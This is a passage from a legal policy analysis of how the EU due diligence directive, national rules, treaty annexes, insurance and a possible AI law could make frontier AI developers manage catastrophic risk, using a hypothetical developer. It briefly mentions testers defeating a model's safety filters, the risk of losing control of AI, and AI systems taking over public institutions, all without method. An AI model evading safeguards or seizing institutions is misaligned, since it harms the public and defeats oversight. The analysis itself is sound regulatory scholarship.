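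The Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (EU) 2026/1080* (2026) explains that the convention overlaps so much with EU law that only the EU has the power to join, and that only the EU should become a party. The Commission could argue that a treaty the EU has joined binds all its member states anyway. A developer facing a fine could reply, probably correctly, that the directive requires the states themselves to ratify it.

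The member states might still join for an unrelated reason. The EU wants 27 votes in the conference that will oversee the convention, one for each member state. If it can't get them, the Commission should propose letting the member states join alongside the EU. The convention could then meet the condition in Article 3(2) once all 27 had ratified it.

Even then, little would change for the hypothetical developer. The convention sets obligations for governments, and the EU intends to carry them out through the AI Act and other existing laws. Listing the convention in the annex would not clarify whether a stranger's crime counts as an "abuse", or whether customers are part of the chain of activities.

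The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 might be a better choice. All 27 member states are parties, and its ban on developing such weapons is obviously connected to the right to life. Listing it would make it harder for the developer to claim that help with a pathogen is unrelated to the annex. The Commission could try this in 2027, and the listing would take practical effect once the duties begin in July 2029. This is legally possible but has no known advocate, and the developer could object that the convention, too, is addressed to states.

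### National rules for AI developers

Article 4(2) lets national parliaments go further than the directive on matters such as consultation and remedies, and adopt rules for particular products or services. Ireland could require developers of the most capable models to consult biosecurity experts before each release. This requirement would bind the hypothetical developer only if it came under Irish law.

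National law could also strengthen supervision. Under the directive, an authority "may" open an investigation, but FIDH told the European Commission that authorities should have a proactive duty to investigate. Such a duty would make it harder for the Irish authority to ignore credible reports that the developer's filters had failed.

The AI Act limits the rules a national parliament can add. The Council of the European Union describes the Act's rules as "generally based on full harmonisation", which means member states can't impose stricter requirements on matters the Act regulates unless the Act allows it. If Ireland banned the release of any model whose filters had not withstood 500 hours of expert attack, a developer could argue that Ireland was obstructing a product that complied with EU law. Article 4(2) of the CSDDD would be a poor defence, because it only establishes that the CSDDD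 doesn't prevent such rules and doesn't remove limits set by another EU law.

Irish rules would be less open to legal challenge on matters the AI Act does not cover, such as compensation, insurance and directors' duties. Rules on unreleased research models might also withstand a challenge, since the Act excludes much of that work. They could help guard against loss of control, although the developer would question Ireland's right to regulate a laboratory in California.

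A national rule could make insurance compulsory, but the premium alone might not deter a risky release. In the earlier example, an early release had a one in 1,000 chance of causing EUR 1 trillion of damage and earned the developer an extra EUR 200 million. If Ireland required EUR 10 billion of cover, an insurer would expect to pay out an average of EUR 10 million per release. Even a premium of three times that amount would be far less than the developer's gain. Cover for the full EUR 1 trillion would cost at least EUR 1 billion and make the release unprofitable, but no insurer could offer it. The smaller policy could still help if insurers demanded to see the test results before setting the premium.

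A parliament could adopt an insurance rule without waiting for the CSDDD's duties to begin. No European government appears to be planning one for AI catastrophes.

### The 2031 review

The Commission must report on the directive by 26 July 2031 and propose new legislation "if appropriate". Article 36 requires the review to cover three questions that matter for AI.

One question is whether to lower the size thresholds or introduce special rules for high-risk sectors. The directive mentions the option of returning to the limits that applied before the Omnibus cuts, which would cover the invented developer if it were French. A laboratory with no revenue would fall below even the old limits, so covering it would require a sector rule with a different trigger. The Commission's 2022 proposal offers a precedent for sector rules, with lower thresholds for textiles, farming and minerals.

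The Commission must also consider whether to redefine the chain of activities. For the invented developer, this could be the most important change, because its duty could then clearly cover customers' misuse. The Business and Human Rights Centre's *CSDDD downstream impacts of technology* argued for such coverage during the original negotiations, on the grounds that companies had too little incentive to follow voluntary standards. A new definition would need limits, such as covering only foreseeable misuse that could cause severe harm, because a developer can't investigate millions of subscribers.

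The third question is whether the annex should cover more kinds of harm. The Business and Human Rights Centre's *Fitting a technology lens* criticised naming some rights and leaving the rest to a general clause, and suggested a longer list of treaties. For catastrophic risk, it would be more useful to add large-scale loss of life that a company makes possible by failing to control a dangerous technology. This wording would avoid the dispute over who committed the "abuse". Article 36 also mentions harm to good governance, which might one day cover AI systems that take control of public institutions.

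The original directive took almost 28 months from proposal to signature, and member states had two years to turn it into national law. At that pace, a proposal made in July 2031 would affect the developer in late 2035. The change could come sooner, because the Omnibus I Directive took only 12 months to adopt and the Commission doesn't have to wait for the review before proposing a change.

### A new directors' duty or a separate AI law

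The EU can legislate only where its treaties give it the power. Article 50 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union allows it to coordinate national company laws so that companies can operate across borders. Article 114 allows it to harmonise national rules to support the single market. The CSDDD relies on both. New laws under either article need a majority in Parliament and the support of at least 15 member states that together have at least 65% of the EU's population, so a single government cannot block them.

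A directors' duty would fit Article 50 best. It could be stronger than the one the Commission proposed in 2022, which would only have required directors to take harm into account. For example, it could bar directors from approving a release until they had read the test results and recorded why the risk was acceptable. A court could check this from the minutes. But Article 50 concerns companies formed in a member state, so the duty would not cover the invented developer's board in California. Governments would probably also repeat their objection that the EU was interfering with national company law.

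Under Article 114, the EU can reach foreign companies by setting conditions for selling there. EU medicines law, for example, requires a "qualified person" to certify each batch before it goes on sale, and the authorities can suspend that person for failing to do the job properly. An AI law could similarly require a named person to certify that a model had passed its tests. If testers got past the hypothetical developer's filters after 50 hours instead of the promised 500, that person could refuse to sign. The company then couldn't legally sell the model in the EU, though it could still release it in the United States.

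The Court of Justice also limits this power. In 2000 it annulled an EU ban on tobacco advertising because what is now Article 114 only allows laws that remove real obstacles to trade or distortions of competition. The case for a separate AI law would therefore be stronger if several member states had begun to adopt conflicting rules.

If the Commission made a proposal in early 2027 and the legislators took as long as they did over the CSDDD, they would sign the law in mid-2029. A regulation could apply soon afterwards, but member states would need more time to write a directive into national law.

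| Change | Who decides | Earliest likely effect | Named advocates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guidelines that treat product design and use as own operations | Commission | 2027 as advice, July 2029 for the duties | Allison-Hope and Pielemeier, for technology in general |
| AI convention in the annex | Commission, once all member states have ratified it | No realistic date | None known |
| Biological Weapons Convention in the annex | Commission, subject to objection | July 2029 | None known |
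| Duty on authorities to investigate | National parliaments | July 2029 | FIDH, for all sectors |
| Compulsory insurance for AI developers | National parliaments | Whenever one acts | None known in the EU |
| Customers' use in the chain of activities | Parliament and Council | Late 2035 after the review, sooner if the Commission acts early | Business and Human Rights Centre, for technology in general |
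| AI as a high-risk sector | Parliament and Council | As above | None known |
| Directors' duty on catastrophic risk | Parliament and Council | About 2031 | None known |
| Named person who certifies each model | Parliament and Council | About 2030 | None known |

### The case for regulating the company

Legal research on AI and due diligence has not concentrated on catastrophes. In *Human Rights in the AI Supply Chain*, Johnston (2025) examines how well existing due-diligence laws could address harm involved in supplying the materials and processes that AI models need, because harm from using AI already gets more attention. Anyone arguing for a company-level duty on catastrophic risk therefore has to draw on neighbouring fields.

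In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argue that regulators should consider focusing on the large companies that develop the most capable models, rather than on individual models or uses. They suggest that a company's spending on AI research could trigger regulation. This trigger would cover a laboratory with no customers, which the CSDDD's turnover test misses. Regulating companies also suits the risk of losing control of AI, which may depend less on one model's features than on how the company guards its systems and responds to warnings.

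Company law supports a duty on the organisation more clearly than one on its directors. Roe and colleagues preferred direct rules on harm to outsiders, partly because they doubted that judges could assess business decisions. A duty to run certain tests before releasing an AI system would address that concern better than a duty to balance everyone's interests.

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Gabriel Weil proposes using compensation claims instead. American courts would award punitive damages after smaller accidents that could easily have become uninsurable disasters. Article 29 of the CSDDD rules out punitive damages, so the EU would have to amend it to allow them in due-diligence claims.

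### Objections and replies

Human rights law may be the wrong tool. An authority that used the CSDDD to delay a model would be making technology policy under a law designed for supply chains. This objection is a good reason not to rely on guidelines alone, because the elected legislators would never have decided the question. It is much weaker against a separate AI law, or against a new kind of harm that Parliament and the Council themselves wrote into the annex. For a treaty added by delegated act, its strength is in between, because Parliament and the Council could block the addition but wouldn't have to vote for it.

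Critics could also doubt whether the supervisors would understand the models. Even FIDH asks only that they have expertise in human rights and environmental law, which would not help them interpret a pathogen test. If each of the 27 member states hired ten AI specialists, they would need 270 in total, whereas the Code's safety experts recommended 100 staff for the AI Office's safety unit. But the directive lets authorities work with other bodies, and the Commission, which runs the AI Office, will set up their European network. A few national authorities will probably be responsible for most large developers, so sharing specialists seems realistic.

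Businesses worry about doing the same work twice. The American Chamber of Commerce to the EU asked the European Commission to avoid "standalone, duplicative or prescriptive policies". Allison-Hope and Pielemeier suggest that companies run one risk process and take from it whatever each law requires. Lawmakers could reduce the overlap further by accepting the AI Act's model report as evidence and limiting new duties to internal models, consultation and remedies.

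Compliance that exists only on paper is harder to prevent. Covington expects companies to seek reassurance that authorities will respect a documented, good-faith ranking of harms. If they get it, the hypothetical developer could write a careful memo estimating the chance of a pandemic at one in a million, and then launch. The best response is to tie the duty to facts that an outsider can check, such as hours of expert testing or a named person's signature, because a false certificate is easier to punish than an optimistic estimate. A company can still meet all such requirements and have a dangerous model.

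The competitiveness objection is partly right. In the running example, a delay costs the developer EUR 200 million, or 2.5% of its turnover, while an early release has an expected damage of EUR 1 billion. On those figures, the delay is worthwhile if it cuts the risk by more than a fifth. It may not cut the risk that much if a competitor outside the law releases an equally dangerous model in the meantime. The CSDDD covers foreign rivals with large EU sales, but probably not DeepSeek. Rules for smaller developers would also remove the advantage that European companies such as Mistral have from being exempt.

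Finally, developers might leave the EU, though they are more likely to withhold particular products. Meta did this in 2024, when it kept some of its Llama models out of the EU and blamed unpredictable regulation. Withholding a model can take it outside the AI Act, but it doesn't end a duty that covers the company's operations worldwide. To escape the CSDDD, the invented developer would have to cut its EU turnover from EUR 2 billion to EUR 1.5 billion or less and keep it there for two years. Giving up EUR 500 million of sales a year would be an expensive way to avoid due diligence, but it might be worth it if an authority had ordered the developer to stop using its best model. A developer with few European customers would lose much less by leaving, but the directive probably wouldn't have covered it anyway.
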